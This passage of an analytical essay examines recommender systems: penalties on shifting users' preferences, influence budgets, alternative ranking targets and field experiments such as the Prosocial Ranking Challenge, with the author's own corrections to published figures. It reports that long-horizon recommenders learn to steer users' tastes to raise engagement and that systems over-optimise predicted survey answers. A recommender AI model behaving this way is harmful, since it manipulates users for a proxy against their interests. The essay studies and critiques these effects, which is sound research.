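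Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. In the table below, the first three columns of figures are totals over a run, averaged over 1,000 runs, and the fourth is their sum. The last column is the difference between the first two, which is D measured from initial preferences.

| System | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by random-feed preferences | Sum | D |
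|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 | 3.72 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 | 7.57 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 | −0.93 |

The long-horizon system had the highest engagement, but its choices scored slightly below zero when judged by users' initial preferences. Its summed score was 35% lower than the myopic system's, which was 40% lower than the penalised system's. The penalised system's lead is less impressive than it sounds, because it was trained to maximise that same sum. It also had 30% less engagement than the unpenalised long-horizon system, a substantial loss, though Carroll and colleagues call it slight.

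The penalised system's D is negative, so D is not a true distance. The system's choices fit users' earlier preferences slightly better than their current ones. Harm can also occur when D is negative. If a feed makes someone jaded, so that items once worth 0.5 a step are now worth 0.3, D over ten steps is −2, and a reviewer who looked only for high values would miss the harm. The training objective does not have this problem because it also counts the user's current enjoyment.

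Those results come from systems trained on the true simulated users. A platform would have to train and evaluate its systems with the learned model instead. In a test of this approach, the model correctly ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one. Its estimate of the penalised system's summed score was close to the truth (15.15 against 15.52), but its estimate for the unpenalised system was more than double the true figure (7.17 against 3.36). The model was thus less accurate for the system that most needed flagging. One possible reason is that the unpenalised system takes users into states that are rare in the logs.

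The method also depends on assumptions that real platforms may not meet. The choice rule has to be roughly right, although the method still predicted preferences well in a test with a somewhat wrong rule. The logs have to come from varied policies, or the network can't learn how people respond to unfamiliar feeds. Following a theory from economics, the simulated users came to prefer whatever they expected to find convenient, and their choices were more predictable in some regions of taste than in others. The researchers set this up so that a long-horizon system would gain by shifting users' preferences. The simulation also left out beliefs about the world, which affect real tastes.

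### No baseline is neutral

Both D and the test of unambiguous desirability compare a policy with an alternative, and the result can depend heavily on which alternative is used. Suppose that without the system, the user in the two-strategy example would have come to value the later content at 0.6 from the third step, perhaps because their friends liked it. Compared with that alternative, D is 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 instead of 6.4, although the system and its effect on the user are the same.

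Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare the preferences that develop under a policy with those that would develop if someone could see all the content and choose freely among it. The random recommender is a practical substitute. It removes the policy's control over the list, but it isn't neutral, since it favours whatever people upload most. In the simulation, random recommendations also moved users' tastes, in roughly the opposite direction from the other systems. Other possible baselines are a chronological feed, an older recommender and no platform at all. For the news reader, the 2024 paper treats showing ordinary news as inaction because a feed ranked by votes would probably show it, though it describes this choice as somewhat arbitrary.

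Comparisons are still useful without a neutral baseline. If a policy leaves people's preferences far from what they would have been under each of a chronological feed, a random feed and last year's ranker, the choice of baseline hardly affects the conclusion. A change that is large relative to only one of them is weaker grounds for concern.

### Education and frozen tastes

A good teacher also changes what people like. If the later content in the two-strategy example is chess, and a beginner values it at 0.1, then D is 6.4, the same as for gambling. Requiring the original user's agreement doesn't solve the problem of telling these cases apart, because beginners often can't tell what they would come to value.

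Carroll and colleagues accept such false alarms. They describe safe preferences as a region where things shouldn't go too badly, not as a list of every good change, and propose investigating large deviations further. This is reasonable when people use D to decide which policies to examine. It is less convincing when D is part of the training objective, because the system then learns to avoid teaching chess before anyone has considered whether chess is good for people.

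A penalty can also stop people from changing. Carroll and colleagues describe a robot that helps someone play a cooking video game. At first the player likes only delivering finished dishes, but they come to enjoy any task they do. A robot that serves the player's initial preferences has an incentive to stop them from ever picking up an onion, even when picking one up would help them win, because they might come to enjoy it.

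The 2022 objective reduces this danger by keeping present enjoyment in the reward. Suppose a user's friends change their tastes, so that new content is worth 0.9 by the user's current preferences and 0.1 by their initial ones, while ordinary content is worth 0.3 and 0.5. With one penalty term of weight ν, the new content scores 0.9 + 0.1ν and ordinary content scores 0.3 + 0.5ν, so the system keeps recommending ordinary content only if ν is above 1.5. Any weight between 0.68 and 1.5 deters steering in the two-strategy example and still lets the system recommend the new content to this user. But real users differ, and one weight may not work for all of them.

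### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran start from the view that influence on preferences is unavoidable and often good, so a system should have a limited amount of it to spend. They compare the system's policy π with a baseline π₀ that depends on the setting. For a system that teaches, the baseline might be a human tutor, which goes some way towards meeting the objection about education. The gap between the two at time t is

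Δ(t) = d(expected preferences at t under π, expected preferences at t under π₀)

where d is a measure of distance. The policy is acceptable only if

sum of Δ(t) over the period ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every t

B is the budget for the whole period, and δ caps the gap at any one time. In the two-strategy example, suppose the only preference that matters is the value of the later content, and the baseline keeps it at 0.1. Steering creates a gap of 0.8 for eight steps, which uses 6.4 of the budget, so any smaller budget rules it out. A budget of 3 would still allow a gap of 0.3 throughout the ten steps.

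The formula has consequences that Kanwal and Tran don't discuss. It counts a lasting change again at every step, so even a gap of 0.1 exhausts a budget of 3 after 30 steps. Over a long enough period, any permanent change exceeds the budget, however small or welcome, which brings back the problem of frozen tastes. Kanwal and Tran also want the cap to limit how fast preferences change, but it limits the size of the gap. A sudden jump to just below δ therefore passes, while a slow drift that eventually exceeds δ fails. To limit speed, the cap would have to apply to the change in the gap from one step to the next.

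Because the formula compares averages, opposite changes can also cancel out. A policy that is equally likely to push someone to the far left or the far right could leave their expected preferences unchanged and use none of its budget. Averaging the gaps between individual outcomes would avoid this. Kanwal and Tran present the budget as a sketch, without experiments, and leave others to choose the distance, the baseline and both limits. They concede that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when a person's existing path is harmful, as with addiction.

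Two of their other constraints limit which changes the system may use its budget for. One requires that people don't regret the outcome when they judge it by their final preferences, and the converted Bob would meet it. The other forbids a system from making people's factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs shape what they want. This second constraint rules out converting Bob, at least if the theories are false, but allows the app to nudge Diana. It therefore distinguishes two cases that Bob's and Diana's preferences alone could not. But it would not protect everyone, since a person can know the exact odds of every game and still develop a gambling habit.

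## Other targets and what tests of them found

Penalties on preference shifts limit how far a recommender system may change people, but the system still needs a target to maximise. Some alternatives to engagement add a term to the weighted sum or replace it. Others restrict which posts the system may promote, or have it recommend nothing when a recommendation wouldn't help.

### Survey answers and quality ratings

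A platform can add predicted survey answers to its score as another term. It trains a model to predict these answers in the same way as one that predicts replies, with y = 1 if a user said a video was worth their time and y = 0 if not. Because the model learns from similar users and videos, it can estimate the probability of a yes for every candidate video, including those with no survey answers.

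YouTube has described a system of this kind. It asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watch time". It holds back some of these ratings to check its predictions.

Survey answers are scarce even when researchers try hard to get them. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues put a one-question survey in participants' feeds each week. They could analyse about 10,800 answers, while their software recorded 84 million likes, shares and other actions during the experiment, or roughly 7,800 actions for every answer.

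The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. Suppose 70% of viewers are happy with a video, but unhappy viewers are three times as likely to answer. Then 0.7/(0.7 + 3 × 0.3) = 44% of answers will be positive. If the bias were the same for every video, the ranking of videos would not change, because the bias would divide each video's odds of a positive answer by three. The ranking can change if the bias varies between videos, for instance if people annoyed by politics answer more readily than people bored by cookery.

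A system can also over-optimise the predicted answer, so that the prediction rises more than real satisfaction. This happens because the system picks the video with the highest prediction, which tends to be one whose prediction is too high. Suppose a system chooses among 1,000 videos. The true chance that the user would be satisfied averages 60%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the prediction errors have the same standard deviation. If both follow bell curves, the highest prediction will be about 83%, but the true chance for that video will be about 71%.

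Engineers can correct for this by pulling uncertain predictions towards the average, but the correction is reliable only for users and videos like those in the survey. A new ranking shows people videos that used to be rare, for which the model has few survey answers. Creators also adapt. If viewers rate videos with a calm narrator highly, creators will put calm narrators on bad videos too. And if the model relies mostly on viewing time to predict the answers, the new term will largely repeat the engagement terms already in the score.

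Experts supply quality ratings, so using them doesn't require surveying users. One ranker in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Add News, inserts posts from 95 news outlets that two rating organisations, NewsGuard and Ad Fontes, consider reliable. A quarter of the posts come from left-leaning outlets, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones. To choose news posts for a user, the ranker takes 50 posts from the user's recent feeds, finds the five news posts most similar to each, and favours those that come up most often. News can make up at most 15% of what the user sees in a day. The ratings apply to outlets, so a poor article from a reliable newspaper still qualifies.

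### Ranking by declared values

A system can instead ask users what they care about and rank posts accordingly. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* does this with Schwartz's 19 basic values. The language model GPT-4o reads each post and gives it a number v from 0 to 6 for how strongly it expresses each value. The user gives each value a weight w between −1 and 1, and the system sorts posts by

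score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

Suppose a user gives caring a weight of 1, achievement a weight of −0.5 and everything else 0. A post about looking after a sick neighbour, rated 5 for caring and 0 for achievement, scores 5. A post about a promotion, rated 1 for caring and 6 for achievement, scores 1 − 3 = −2.

GPT-4o's labels were about as good as a person's, differing from the average human label by 0.95 points, whereas a single annotator differed from the average of the others by 1.07. But the scale has no score for opposing a value. A post gets 0 for caring whether it has nothing to do with caring or mocks people who look after their neighbours. The sum also favours posts that express several of the user's chosen values, so a joke that expresses none of them tends to rank low. In the experiments, re-ranked feeds expressed more of every group of values than X's feed did.

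In the first experiment, 141 US users of X each saw two versions of their own feed side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they considered important, and said which contained more of that value. They were right 76.1% of the time. In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves and then tried to pick out the feed ranked by those weights. They were right 72.6% of the time if they had changed one weight, and 61.5% if they had changed more than one. Guessing would give 50%. If people guessed at random whenever they didn't recognise the feed, they recognised it in 52%, 45% and 23% of trials.

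These results don't measure welfare, or even whether people preferred the new feed, and each person took part in only one session. The weights chosen by the 47 people who could adjust all 19 are some evidence of what they wanted to see, and had an average correlation of 0.39 with their values as measured by a questionnaire. So what people want to see is related to what they value in life, but a system that inferred one from the other would often be wrong.

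### Ranking by approval across divided groups

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. Community Notes, which adds users' corrections to posts on X, relies on the same idea, and Meta has used bridging as a signal for ranking comments. Diverse Approval, another of the rankers that Stray and colleagues tested, asks a language model to rate from 1 to 5 how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Democrat would find a post, and to do the same for an average Republican. The post's score is the lower of the two ratings.

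The bridging score is the lower of the two parties' numbers, so a post with 5 from one party and 1 from the other scores 1, while a post with 3 from both scores 3. Both posts have the same average, so using the lower number addresses Gârbacea's objection that averages hide disagreement. The ranker replaces the political and social posts in a feed with ones that score at least 3. But the numbers are a language model's guesses, which the researchers did not systematically check, and no Democrats or Republicans rated these posts.

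A second kind of bridging ranker looks only at how people write. Stray and colleagues used Perspective, a set of classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit, to compute

score = b − ½p − ½t

Here b is the average score for six good qualities, such as reasoning, compassion and curiosity. The number p is the average score for fearmongering, stereotyping and a combined measure of moral outrage, scapegoating and alienation, and t is the average score for toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on people's identity. A simpler version of the ranker uses only b.

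Suppose a gentle post about a hospital bill has b = 0.6 and no bad qualities, and an angrier but better argued post has b = 0.7, p = 0.5 and t = 0.3. The simpler version puts the angry post first, but the full version lowers its score to 0.7 − 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.3 and puts the gentle post first. Both versions give a post the same score for every reader. The feed is still partly personal because the platform chose the posts in it for each user.

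Classifiers like these can also be over-optimised. The researchers had planned to include "nuance" among the good qualities, but dropped it when they found that its classifier mostly detected long comments. If a platform had used that classifier for years, people would have learned to write longer comments.

The fifth ranker, Challenging Stereotypes, replaces the most political 20% of the feed with posts that contradict what people expect of each party, such as a report that Texas produces more solar energy than California.

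### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray and colleagues tested all five rankers on Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025. Each time a participant opened a feed, a browser extension intercepted the first few dozen posts, and a server reordered, removed or added posts. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 US adults to one of the rankers or to a control group that kept the platforms' own order. The control group's posts passed through the same server so that any delay was the same for everyone. The experiment lasted six months, but most participants had used a new ranking for only three to four months by the last survey.

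The polarisation index measures how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other, and how comfortable they are having friends in each. The experience index is based on whether people said they had, on each platform in the past two weeks, learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, seen something that affected them badly or seen something bad for the world. The table shows differences from the control group, with daggers marking those significant at the 5% level.

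| Ranker | Polarisation (SD) | Good experiences (SD) | Facebook (min/day) | X (min/day) | Reddit (min/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good qualities only | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Good minus bad qualities | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
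| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Across all five rankers, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards the two parties, measured on a 100-degree scale, narrowed by 1.5 degrees from an average of about 40, although this part of the result is significant only at the 10% level. Stray and colleagues compare the narrowing to two and a half years of the recent rise in polarisation. About half of it seems to have come from people feeling less warmly towards their own party, which is not obviously a benefit.

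The evidence for the fall in polarisation is also weaker than that for the fall in good experiences (0.038 standard deviations). The researchers had planned to test ten main outcomes, which gives a fair chance that at least one will be significant by luck. A strict correction for this would require a p-value below 0.005. By my calculation from the published estimates and standard errors, only the fall in good experiences would meet that threshold.

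The survey's closest measure of participants' own welfare was a set of five questions about whether they had felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives. The rankers changed this measure by −0.003 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about −0.04 to 0.03). In the large deactivation trial, leaving Facebook improved people's mood by 0.06 standard deviations, and an effect of that size would probably have shown up here. But participants spent only about eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites in the browser, and the extension could not alter the feeds on their phones. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a full change of ranking would do.

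The two rankers that clearly worsened people's experiences both insert posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Add News reduced polarisation the most but also worsened experiences the most, and it didn't measurably improve knowledge of the news. The ranker that subtracts bad qualities from good ones reduced polarisation about as much as Add News, with no clear effect on experiences.

### What happened to engagement

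The paper found mixed effects on engagement, although its title claims less polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement". It reports that the rankers together cut active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and raised it by 0.32 on X. These figures are almost identical to those for the two Perspective rankers alone, so one set is probably a mistake. A simple average of the five rankers in the table is −0.29 minutes on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X.

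The differences are small in minutes, but some are large as percentages. Participants averaged only about three minutes a day on X, where the ranker that demoted toxic posts raised their use by about 16% and Diverse Approval cut it by about 17%. On Facebook, a loss of 0.37 minutes is nearly 7%, and a gain on X would not offset that loss for Meta.

In *Another algorithm is possible*, Stray tells Stafford that the team doesn't know why the platforms differ. Stafford speculates that X's ranking had become so infuriating that people found the alternatives a relief and stayed longer. That would fit four of the five rankers, but not Diverse Approval. If he is right, X's way of pursuing engagement was reducing it. This is possible because a ranker that maximises predicted replies doesn't necessarily maximise the time people spend on the platform.

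Extra time on X is not evidence of greater welfare either, because the new order may only have made the feed more moreish.

### Limits on hostile and extreme posts

A narrower approach keeps the platform's ranking and only moves certain posts down. In the browser-extension experiment on X (Piccardi and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), a language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. According to Stray and colleagues, polarisation fell by 2.1 degrees after ten days with these posts lower in the feed. That is slightly more than in Stray and colleagues' own experiment, perhaps because the extension targeted the hostile posts directly. Ten days is too short to show whether the effect would last, and the outcome is again a political attitude.

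In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, an eight-week experiment on Bluesky, William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 US Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed the newest first. The third, which they call "diversified extremity", moved posts from very frequent posters down the feed, made toxic posts less likely to appear and made constructive ones more likely to appear.

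According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, the engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological one before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Its users came to think that their network was more hostile to the other party, and they underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. The diversified feed contained less toxic and outraged content than the engagement feed, and its users judged other people's disapproval of toxic posts more accurately.

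A feed in which a few angry accounts post all day gives users a false impression of what most people think. Limiting those accounts partly corrected that impression. This result is more informative than the finding that the feed showed fewer toxic posts, which mainly confirms that the software worked as designed.

People with the diversified feed also enjoyed Bluesky more after the election than people with the engagement feed. Enjoyment is a closer measure of welfare than polarisation is, although here it covers only their experience of the app, not their lives in general. The experiment provides much less evidence about lost engagement, because participants had to log in twice a day and post, like, share or comment at least three times a week, so they couldn't stay away from a dull feed without breaking the rules. Bluesky's users also lean left, so the results may not carry over to other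 platforms.

Too much filtering can mislead people in the opposite direction. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four experiments with 7,295 people on a simulated platform. A bridging algorithm reduced the moral and emotional political content in their feeds, but led them to underestimate how common some of it was.

### Recommending nothing

A feed always has another post to offer, even when the user would be better off without it. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, consider when a system should stay silent. They study suggestions of places to go, where a poor one costs the user a journey. The net benefit of an outing is U = V − C, its enjoyment minus the cost of travel in time and money. They propose two rules:

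- **Probability rule:** recommend a place only if the probability that U is at least 0 is no lower than a threshold α.
- **Regret rule:** recommend a place only if it is expected to fall short of the best available option by no more than a tolerance ε.

If no place passes, the system leaves the choice to the user. Otherwise it ranks the places that pass in the usual way.

Uğurel and Yabe simulated 250 people in an invented city for 60 days and compared the results on the last day.

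| System | Mean net benefit | Outings not worth the journey | People worse off than without the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 0.052 | 41.5% | n/a |
| Standard ranking | 0.089 | 36.7% | 39.7% |
| Probability rule (α = 0.6) | 0.231 | 24.8% | 32.2% |
| Regret rule (ε = 0.94) | 0.242 | 22.8% | 31.3% |
| Perfect knowledge of preferences | 0.377 | 17.6% | 27.8% |

Both rules help, but by less than the paper claims. It reports that they close about two-thirds of the gap between standard ranking and ranking with perfect knowledge, and leave roughly 30% fewer people harmed. By the figures in the table, the better rule closes 53% of the gap and leaves 21% fewer people harmed. Stricter thresholds eventually made results worse because the system withheld good suggestions along with bad ones.

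The regret rule is also stricter than its description. Uğurel and Yabe say it compares a suggestion with what users would have found on their own, but their formula compares it with the best option in the city. Suppose a user would have found a café worth 0.2, the system could suggest one worth 0.5, and the best in the city is worth 0.9. The suggestion would leave the user 0.3 better off, but its regret is 0.4, so a tolerance of 0.3 would block it.

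A video feed could apply the same idea by suggesting that the user stop. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, suppose a video is worth 1.6 to a user who still wants more and nothing to one who has had enough, and that spending the time elsewhere is worth 1. If the user still wants more with probability s, the next video has an average net benefit of 1.6s − 1, so the system should suggest stopping once s falls below 62.5%. The probability rule with α = 0.5 would continue until s fell below 50%, because it depends only on how often recommendations disappoint, not on how much the user loses when they do.

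Unlike the other tests, this one measures welfare directly, but only because the researchers wrote the formula for it. A real platform would have to estimate how much each person benefits from surveys or from experiments in which people take breaks from the platform, and a company that earns money from advertising has little reason to run them.

### Who bears the cost and who chooses

Companies can be reluctant to adopt these targets if doing so reduces use. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* cites research in which platforms often choose which changes to launch based on engagement, even when they collect other measures. Jason Burton tested other ways of selecting content, and in the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized*, he and his colleagues suggest that regulation may be necessary because of this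 reluctance. The EU already applies some pressure by imposing a duty on platforms to reduce systemic risks.

Giving users what they ask for has a different drawback, since they may ask not to hear from people they disagree with. Ranking tweets by users' stated preferences removed many tweets by their political opponents, and value weights could have a similar effect if a user set tradition to 1 and tolerance to −1. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* suggests limiting how far a user can move each value from its usual level in other people's feeds, so that nobody can remove it completely. Bridging also avoids the problem, but it may give a low rank to minority views that larger groups find uninteresting. For example, a campaign for a small religious community could score below 3 with both parties even if it offended nobody.

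Someone also has to choose which values a ranker promotes. Users can set the weights with sliders, but researchers wrote the list of values and a language model determines what counts as caring. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the organisers picked two rankers and a panel of academics helped to select the other three. Participants agreed to small changes in their feeds but did not choose what those changes would promote. Stray and colleagues say they want to make conflict constructive rather than eliminate it, but a ranker that subtracts points for moral outrage will also demote justified anger.

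A government or a platform's owner could use the same software to promote obedience or hide criticism. The risk is smaller when users can see the weights, change them and switch the ranker off. Bluesky allows this to some extent, because users can subscribe to feeds other people have built and its default feed is chronological. But most people leave default settings alone, so whoever sets the default largely decides how their feeds are ranked.
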